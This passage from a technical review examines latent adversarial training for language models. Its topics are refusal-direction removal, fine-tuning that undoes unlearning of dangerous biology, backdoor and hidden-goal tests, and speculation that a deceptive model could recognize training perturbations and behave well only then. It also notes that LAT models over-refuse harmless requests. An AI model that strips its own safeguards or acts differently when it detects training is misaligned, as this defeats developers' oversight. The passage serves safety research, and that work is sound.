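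Researchers took pairs of harmful and harmless requests and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the activations in each pair differed most. The first two directions accounted for 54% and 20% of the variance in these differences in the LAT model, compared with 49% and 5% in the original model and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. LAT made the second direction much more important and concentrated the differences into fewer directions overall.

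They then removed one direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. They used each model's own direction as well as directions estimated from the original and LAT models.

| Model under attack | Its own direction removed | The original model's direction removed | The LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
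| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model did worst when attacked with its own direction. But in each of the two right-hand columns, where the same direction is applied to all three models, the LAT model refused most often. It did worst against its own direction because that direction was more effective for the attacker, and it also worked better on the other two models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that training under perturbations gives the model a more complete representation of refusal, which an attacker can then extract.

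Several of these differences are small. The LAT model's 16.9% and the original's 20.4% have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.8 points, so chance could explain the gap. The embedding-trained model's 38.1% is clearly higher than either. Anyone with access to a model's activations can compute that model's own direction, so the own-direction column is the most relevant for a downloadable model.

Removing a refusal direction estimated at layer 14 of 32 worked best on all three models, so LAT did not move refusal to another layer. Estimating and removing directions at layers 2 to 4 instead made the LAT model produce mostly invalid responses, and only invalid ones at layers 2 and 3. LAT had perturbed layer 4, which might explain the problem there, but the cause at layers 2 and 3 is unknown. Invalid responses show only that the attack broke the model, so testers should count them separately from refusals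 and harmful answers.

These results come from one model and untargeted LAT. They do not show how targeted LAT at several layers would affect refusal. Removing the first two directions together would be a harder test of a model in which the second matters so much.

### Unlearning undone by brief fine-tuning

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of tampering attacks on models trained with LAT and its alternatives. They trained Llama-3-8B to forget dangerous biology with eight unlearning methods and saved eight checkpoints from each. They added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five methods that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model itself. The tampering attacks perturbed the embeddings, perturbed the activations at layer 5, removed some weights, or fine-tuned the model on forbidden, related or unrelated text.

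They rated each method by how much biology accuracy it removed, minus the damage to general ability. If $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests, the unlearning score is

$$S = \frac{(W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}) - (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})}{W_{\text{before}} - 0.25}.$$

The 0.25 is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the model can only guess on the forbidden subject and has lost no general ability. For RMU with LAT, biology accuracy fell by 0.38 and general ability by 0.05. Dividing the difference of 0.33 by 0.45 gives a score of 0.73.

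The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. The three middle columns give biology accuracy.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
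| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

ELM trains a model to write as if it didn't know the subject. PB&J removes selected directions from the model's activations, and RepNoise makes the model's activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Gradient difference raises the loss on forbidden text while keeping it low on other text.

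RMU with LAT ranked sixth of the eight methods, below RMU alone. Its biology accuracy was higher before the attacks, and it did not resist them better. Tampering raised accuracy by 32 points with LAT and 31 without, and prompt attacks raised it by 7 points with LAT and 8 without. In Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier experiment on Zephyr-7B, however, LAT made RMU's unlearning more thorough. The ranking shows that this improvement is not reliable. It doesn't show that LAT always makes RMU worse, because the two groups used different models and very different RMU settings, and the ranking rests on one checkpoint per method.

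Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps or fewer recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had kept the model useful, although their full list of settings also includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step recovered more than 25 points from six of the eight methods. Only TAR largely resisted, but its model could barely write fluently, so this resistance has little practical value.

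The single step used harmless biology text, so the model probably did not learn the dangerous material from the attack. Skill at multiple-choice tests could explain part of the recovery, but tampering raised scores to at least 57% for every method except TAR, well above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer, so most of these models had probably kept much of the knowledge.

The effort required also supports this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still did poorly after 10,000 steps. The experiments used different models and data, so 16 steps and 10,000 are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

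### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Tampering with a model that stays on its developer's servers can be a useful test if the results help predict the effects of future prompts. On 64 of the 65 models in Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models and worse on the other five. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract, but not as a guarantee.

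The estimate can also be far too cautious. Tampering brought the circuit-breaker model to 66%, while the best prompt attack reached 28%. This could mean that much better prompts remain undiscovered or that no prompt can do what fine-tuning does, and these results don't show which.

Gentler attacks were more useful for predicting which models are more vulnerable. The success of embedding attacks, activation attacks, weight removal and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. Their correlation with the success of the secret attack was weaker, and remained clear only for weight removal and fine-tuning on unrelated text.

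Combining prompt attacks with tampering predicted the worst prompt attack somewhat better than prompt attacks alone. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack. It also poorly predicted results on a different biology test from the institute, so robustness on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

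Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks with nine versions of Llama-3-8B, including the one Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT. Attacks succeeded on every safety-trained version. Fine-tuning again usually did better than the five prompt attacks, but not usually better than Cascade, a commercial attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. With only nine models, this experiment gives little evidence of how well tampering predicts jailbreaks.

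### Separating stored behavior from forced output

The most informative control for any of these attacks is a model that never learned the behavior. Suppose a model has been trained to forget a subject, and an attack raises its accuracy on that subject from 26% to 60%. If the same attack raises a model that never learned the subject from 26% to 32%, then 28 of the 34 points gained probably reflect knowledge that remained in the first model after unlearning. If the second model reaches 58%, nearly all of the first model's gain comes from the attack itself.

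The control should resemble the tested model in every other way, because a model that knows more general biology will also learn dangerous biology faster. Jain and colleagues' story experiment included such a control, but training one from scratch is expensive for large models. It is cheaper to teach invented facts to one copy of a model, make it unlearn them, and then attack it alongside a copy that never saw them. That would test the unlearning method, though dangerous knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove than recently taught facts.

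A test for a suspected backdoor should use a clean version of the same model as a control. An attack that targets the sentence "I HATE YOU" will probably make both models produce it. The result is informative if the suspect model needs a much smaller perturbation than the clean one, or if a single perturbation works on many more prompts in the suspect model.

Both models must be attacked with the same size limit, number of steps, number of attempts and scoring method. The Harry Potter experiment shows why the number of attempts matters, since 100 attempts recovered much of the knowledge without any attack. Tice and colleagues made a good matched comparison by running the same search over noise on their honest models too.

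Testers should also record how much effort an attack needs, not just whether it succeeds. They can gradually increase the perturbation size or the number of fine-tuning steps and note when the behavior returns. Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning test is strong evidence because training on only two examples brought so much back. For activation attacks, the normal distance between the activations of different prompts gives a useful scale. A perturbation much smaller than that distance is more likely to resemble the effect of a real prompt than one many times larger.

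Different attacks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Activation attacks alone would have suggested that O'Brien and colleagues' model with circuit breakers and LAT had lost its dangerous knowledge, but brief fine-tuning broke the safeguard.

A failed attack also needs a control, because the attack may be weak or the model may make the attack's gradients useless. The tester can try the same attack on a model known to hide the behavior, such as a password-locked one. Activation noise barely helped the password-locked mathematics model, which certainly had the ability, so the same noise failing on another model is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

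## Whether robustness shows that the intended goal was learned

A model could withstand all of these attacks and still pursue a goal its developers never intended. Testers use each attack to elicit a behavior they have specified, such as answering a harmful request, but a proxy goal may lead to behavior that nobody thought to specify. Robustness to perturbed activations is some evidence of how the model will behave on unseen inputs, but only on those that produce activations similar to those of a training input and call for the same response. On other inputs, LAT may leave a proxy goal in place or even strengthen it.

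### What low loss under perturbation guarantees

Suppose LAT has worked perfectly at one training input $x$ with desired output $y$, meaning that the loss stays below a threshold $\tau$ for every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. Take a new input $x'$ of the same length whose right answer is also $y$ and whose activations lie within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. The difference between their activations is then one of the perturbations the model already withstands, so the model's loss on $x'$ is also below $\tau$.

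This is the strongest argument for treating robustness as evidence of safety. It applies whatever the model's goal is, and the developer doesn't need to know what $x'$ is. For example, a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 could not act on them if seeing them moved its activations by less than $\varepsilon$.

For the same reason, robustness is weak evidence about which goal a model learned. A robustness guarantee covers inputs where the right answer is the same as in training, and on those inputs a proxy goal often leads to the same action as the intended goal. For example, a delivery robot that heads for red things will still go to the red door on every input the guarantee covers.

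### Triggers that are too large or too abrupt

A trigger may move the activations further than $\varepsilon$, as the strong version of the secret phrase did in the spam filter. In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn suggested that the limit should at least not exceed what the model's weights could produce from a real input. The post's author estimated that maximum by multiplying together the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weight matrix. If that eigenvalue is 2 at each of 30 layers, the product is over a billion. A limit that large would cover any trigger, but it would also let the Surgeon win every time.

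The adversary may miss even a trigger within the limit. The guarantee requires low loss for every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$, but PGD tests only some of them. One reader imagined an activation that becomes very large when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and linked this example to a broader worry that bad behavior may not vary continuously with the activations.

Suppose the behavior depends on $\max(0, a-5)$, where the activation $a$ is 0 on ordinary inputs. With $\varepsilon = 6$, the adversary is allowed to raise $a$ to 5.5, which would trigger the behavior. But small changes to $a$ have no effect, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is exactly zero and PGD doesn't change it. Random starting points hardly help, because if the layer has 1,000 activations, a random perturbation of length 6 typically changes each by about 0.19, and $a$ has to change by more than 5.

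The adversary must also be able to change everything that differs between the two inputs. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues let it change only the activations at the prompt's positions. At a hidden layer, the activations at the answer's positions also contain information about the prompt, so a real jailbreak would change those too. Robustness to attacks on the prompt's positions at such a layer therefore strictly guarantees only the first token of the answer.

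### When ignoring the coin gives the lowest loss

The right answer may also change within the limit, and then LAT trains the model to be wrong. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and still ran to the right end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal.

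An agent like this can still collect many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that could only move right, jump right or move down and right got it in 55.50%.

Now suppose an agent chooses between left and right using the score

$$z = a\,p + b,$$

and goes right if $z$ is positive. The activation $p$ is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The weight $a$ sets how much the coin's position matters, and $b$ is a fixed preference for going right. An agent that seeks the coin might have $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and one that always goes right might have $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. Both have a score of 2 on every training level and the same loss, $\log(1+e^{-2}) = 0.127$.

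Suppose LAT starts from the agent that seeks the coin and lets the adversary change $p$ by up to 2. The worst change turns $p$ from 1 into −1, as if the coin were on the left. The coin in the game hasn't moved, so training still rewards going right. With a learning rate of 1, the agent changes as follows:

| | $a$ | $b$ | Score, coin on the right | Score, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
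| One ordinary step | 2.12 | 0.12 | 2.24 | −2 |
| One LAT step | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Two LAT steps | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2 | 0.88 |

After two steps of LAT, the agent goes right even when the coin is on the left. Its score on the training levels is still 2, so its behavior there would not reveal that its goal has changed. An agent that seeks the coin has to depend on the activation that encodes the coin's position, which the adversary can attack, whereas an agent with a fixed preference for going right doesn't need that activation.

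This argument rests on an invented agent, not a measurement. In a real network, the adversary might also disturb whatever makes the agent prefer the right, and training would then weaken the proxy too. The result also depends on the size of the perturbation. If the adversary can change $p$ by only 0.5, the coin always seems to be on the right, and one LAT step changes the score for a coin on the left only from −2 to −1.87. The developer therefore needs a limit on the perturbation that is large enough to cover unknown triggers but too small to change the correct answer, and such a limit may not exist.

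Jailbreaks are a better fit for LAT because the right response to a harmful request is a refusal, however the attacker disguises the request. But the same problem can arise if a perturbation makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Training the model to refuse anyway may also teach it to refuse harmless requests, which could be one reason LAT models refuse so often.

For the game agent, the remedy is to move the real coin, so that the reward moves with it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it. How much variety is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the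 corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

An adversary can help provide this variety by choosing whole training levels instead of perturbing activations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. A level with the coin on the left has high regret for an agent that always goes right. The paper reports that this helps the agent learn the intended goal. An adversary that looks for levels with low reward can fail, because in some levels even the best agent would get little reward.

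### The same effect in digit classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers provide evidence that robust training can teach a model to ignore what matters. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the classifier would still give the right label if each pixel changed by at most 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1.

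One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to make each look like a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The certified classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images. It had kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, but the correct answers had changed. Because the certificate covers every perturbation up to the limit, a weak attack such as PGD can't explain this failure.

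In tests, every robust classifier agreed with people less often than an undefended one did, and training against larger perturbations reduced agreement further. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

Tramèr and colleagues explain it with a simple model that resembles the coin example. The true class determines one feature, which is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. A second feature, the proxy, is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the class about 95% of the time in the training data but only about half the time elsewhere. An adversary that can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the sign of the proxy. A classifier that relies on the proxy is therefore about 95% accurate under attack on the training data, but little better than guessing elsewhere.

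These experiments perturbed pixels, and distances between activations may reflect meaning better. But Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance measure that always puts inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Measuring distance between activations can therefore help only if the network already separates the cases that matter. A network trained only on coins on the right may not represent a coin on the left very differently from one on the right.

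Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made robust classifiers agree with people more often. But when the training perturbations were large, these classifiers still did worse than an undefended one.

### Evidence that a general disposition can transfer

The best evidence that LAT can teach something more general comes from training on personality statements. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, learning to reject statements such as "I insult people" also made models refuse harmful requests, as one would expect if the training had strengthened a considerate character.

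But every desired answer in this version is the same sentence, "I do not agree with this statement". A model that is considerate and a model that always says no therefore get the same loss, just as an agent that seeks the coin and one that always goes right do. The earlier version by Le and colleagues is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, since it included many statements to agree with and still made Llama-3 resist most jailbreaks. But that model also refused nearly all the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so its robustness may have come partly from a tendency to refuse.

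The July paper also cites Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found that the traits models report often don't predict how they behave. A model's robust disagreement with "I insult people" is therefore weak evidence about its character unless its behavior also changes in tasks that look quite different, including ones where the considerate response is to help.

### Safeguards or unreadable internals

LAT might also remove the adversary's access to a bad behavior without removing the behavior. Jozdien, a commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training*, raised this worry by asking whether training would push a model to encrypt its internals. Jermyn hoped training would instead produce a real safeguard, where the model recognizes a thought such as "kill people" and doesn't act on it.

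Another reader replied that a model could encrypt its own activations only if it knew about them and could control them, which would be very difficult. This is a good objection to the idea that a model hides its thoughts on purpose, but training could make a behavior harder to find without the model intending it. One reader later pointed out that "encrypted" might only mean slightly beyond what the Surgeon can identify.

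A small calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the strength of a bad behavior is

$$s = k\,\max(0,\, a - t),$$

where $a$ is an activation that is 0 on ordinary inputs, $t$ is the threshold at which the behavior starts, and $k$ sets how fast it grows. Let $k = 5$ and $t = 2$. An adversary that can raise $a$ to 3 produces a strength of 5, and a real trigger that raises $a$ to 10 produces 40.

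Training can weaken the behavior by lowering $k$ or by raising $t$. At $a = 3$, the strength changes by 1 for each unit of $k$ and by 5 for each unit of $t$, so gradient descent changes $t$ five times as much as $k$. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives $k = 4.8$ and $t = 3$. The adversary can no longer produce the behavior, so the gradient is zero and training stops. The real trigger still produces a strength of 33.6, which is 84% of what it produced before.

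A stronger adversary would find this behavior again, so readers of the post discussed how strong the Surgeon should be. One suggested training it alongside the model or giving it more computing power, and Jermyn liked the idea. Another asked whether a Surgeon could be strong enough to find hidden behavior and still lose to a model that does what its developers want. They had no experiments to draw on. Abbas and colleagues later found that LAT concentrated one model's representation of refusal in fewer directions, which is the opposite of encryption, but they did not look for hidden behavior.

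### Models that already deceive

Jermyn thought LAT could prevent deception but not remove it once it was established. Early deception would probably depend on a switch like the one in the RSA-2048 example, controlled by a part of the network that detects whether the model is in training. The Surgeon could find and flip that switch. A model that was already thoroughly deceptive might have arranged its internals to make such a switch hard to find, so LAT would have to start at the beginning of training.

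This plan assumes that deception develops gradually. A reader of the post asked whether a more capable model might become deceptive too suddenly for the Surgeon to catch it early. Jermyn replied that this probably depends on how developers build the model, since one assembled from pretrained parts could become deceptive more abruptly than one trained from scratch.

Researchers have done what Jermyn advised against and applied LAT to language models after pretraining. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to weaken backdoors that other people had planted, which shows that it can work on hidden behavior that is already in place. But a backdoor is an easier target than a deceptive model. It responds to a fixed condition, and even the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned their behavior from examples that researchers wrote. Jermyn's deceptive model behaves well because it recognizes that it is in training.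 If it could also recognize LAT's perturbations, it might behave well only while they were present.

### Whether models notice perturbations

The coverage argument limits this strategy. If a real input produces exactly the same activations as an adversary's perturbation, the later layers produce the same output for both. A model could respond differently only if the adversary's perturbations differ from the effects of real inputs. They probably often do, because PGD searches for the most damaging change rather than the most natural one.

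When the adversary changes only the prompt's positions, the model has another possible clue. The information that the answer's positions gathered from the original prompt in earlier layers may not match the altered prompt.

Several experiments show that models can notice changes to their activations. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (May 2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed four models two sentences, disturbed the activations on one, and asked which it was. They used either random noise or dropout, a method developers sometimes use in training that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When the disturbance was strong enough, all four models were right at least about 80% of the time, and two Qwen models were always right.

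The disturbance might have made the models choose that sentence regardless of the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked the models which sentence was about a given topic. The models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly over a range of strengths at which they could locate the disturbance.

Telling the two kinds of disturbance apart was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so. Given a choice between "masking" and "jitter", it chose "jitter" for up to 89.6% of the sentences with noise.

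In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors representing particular concepts to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

A model's answer may also understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its residual stream contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

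The ability seems to depend on the kind of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each stage of its development. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave many false alarms and could not tell whether an injection had occurred. After DPO, it detected some injections with almost no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO in their LAT method for removing backdoors, so that method might also help a model notice the attack, though nobody has tested this.

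Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected vectors. The best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. They also give a formula for how detectable a perturbation should be. If activations normally vary with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a simple detector that knows the direction to look in has a signal-to-noise ratio of

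$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

which is the size of $\delta$ measured in standard deviations. An adversary with an ordinary limit on length can use directions in which activations normally vary so little that even a small change stands out. With whitened perturbations, the ratio equals the length of $z$ and so can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Whitening should therefore make LAT's attacks harder to notice.

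Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that their models could report a perturbation without being able to counteract it. Steering five of the models toward wrong answers worked 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training than before. This was partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong perturbations that made the originals produce nonsense.

None of these experiments used perturbations from a LAT adversary, and none found a model that behaved well because it noticed a perturbation. But LAT could teach a model to do this, because it rewards good behavior when the activations are perturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model has a reason to behave differently if it can recognize training. It can give the expected answer during training, which avoids an unwanted update, and the answer it prefers at other times. Developers can remove the clue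 that dropout provides by not using dropout, but LAT requires perturbations.

One simple check is to give a LAT model harmless requests while adding random noise to its activations. If it refuses far more often than a comparison model under the same noise, it may have learned to refuse in response to the noise itself.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers can test whether LAT changes a model's goal by running it on models whose hidden goals they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviors with example conversations or with documents describing them, then trained the models not to admit to the behaviors. All of the models still showed their behaviors more strongly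 than the original Llama. There are also smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, on which repeated LAT runs would take less compute.

A test could work like this:

1. Choose a behavior with a known condition. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.
2. Train copies of the model on good answers to other users, using ordinary fine-tuning, random noise, untargeted LAT and targeted LAT. No training prompt should mention Anthropic.
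3. Write test prompts that meet the condition, and measure how far their activations lie from those of the nearest training prompts with the same right answer.
4. Measure the behavior on these prompts, then retrain each copy briefly on a few examples of it, alongside a model that never had it.

If LAT only provides coverage, the behavior should disappear on prompts within $\varepsilon$ of the training data but continue on those further away. If it disappears on both and comes back no faster than it emerges in the model that never had it, LAT has probably removed it. If a copy withstands the training attack but still flatters Anthropic researchers on nearby prompts, that would suggest LAT had trained it to defeat the adversary instead.

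Asking the model could provide further evidence. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes models describe behaviors they learned in fine-tuning. It got correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. However, it also makes models report behaviors they don't have, so researchers would need to compare a model's report with one from a clean model.

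Removing a behavior does not necessarily change the goal behind it. Another model that Shenoy and colleagues studied is better suited to testing for a change in goal, because it has 52 behaviors that all serve one hidden goal, getting high scores from a reward model. With the add-on, it reported having 16 of the behaviors but never mentioned the goal. Researchers could use targeted LAT against half of the behaviors and then test the other half. If more of the untreated behaviors disappeared than after ordinary fine-tuning against the first half, that would be evidence that LAT had affected the goal.

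Testing whether LAT can strengthen a proxy would take fewer resources in CoinRun. Researchers could first train an agent with randomly placed coins, so that it learns to seek them, and then continue training with the coin always on the right. They would compare LAT with ordinary training and random noise, using several perturbation sizes. If the coin argument is correct, agents trained with large latent perturbations should stop seeking the coin sooner than the others.

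As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run LAT on the AuditBench models. Researchers planted behaviors in these models with brief fine-tuning, so even if LAT removed those behaviors, a goal that developed over a long training run could be much harder to remove. As with backdoors, the result would also mean little if ordinary fine-tuning removed the planted goal too.
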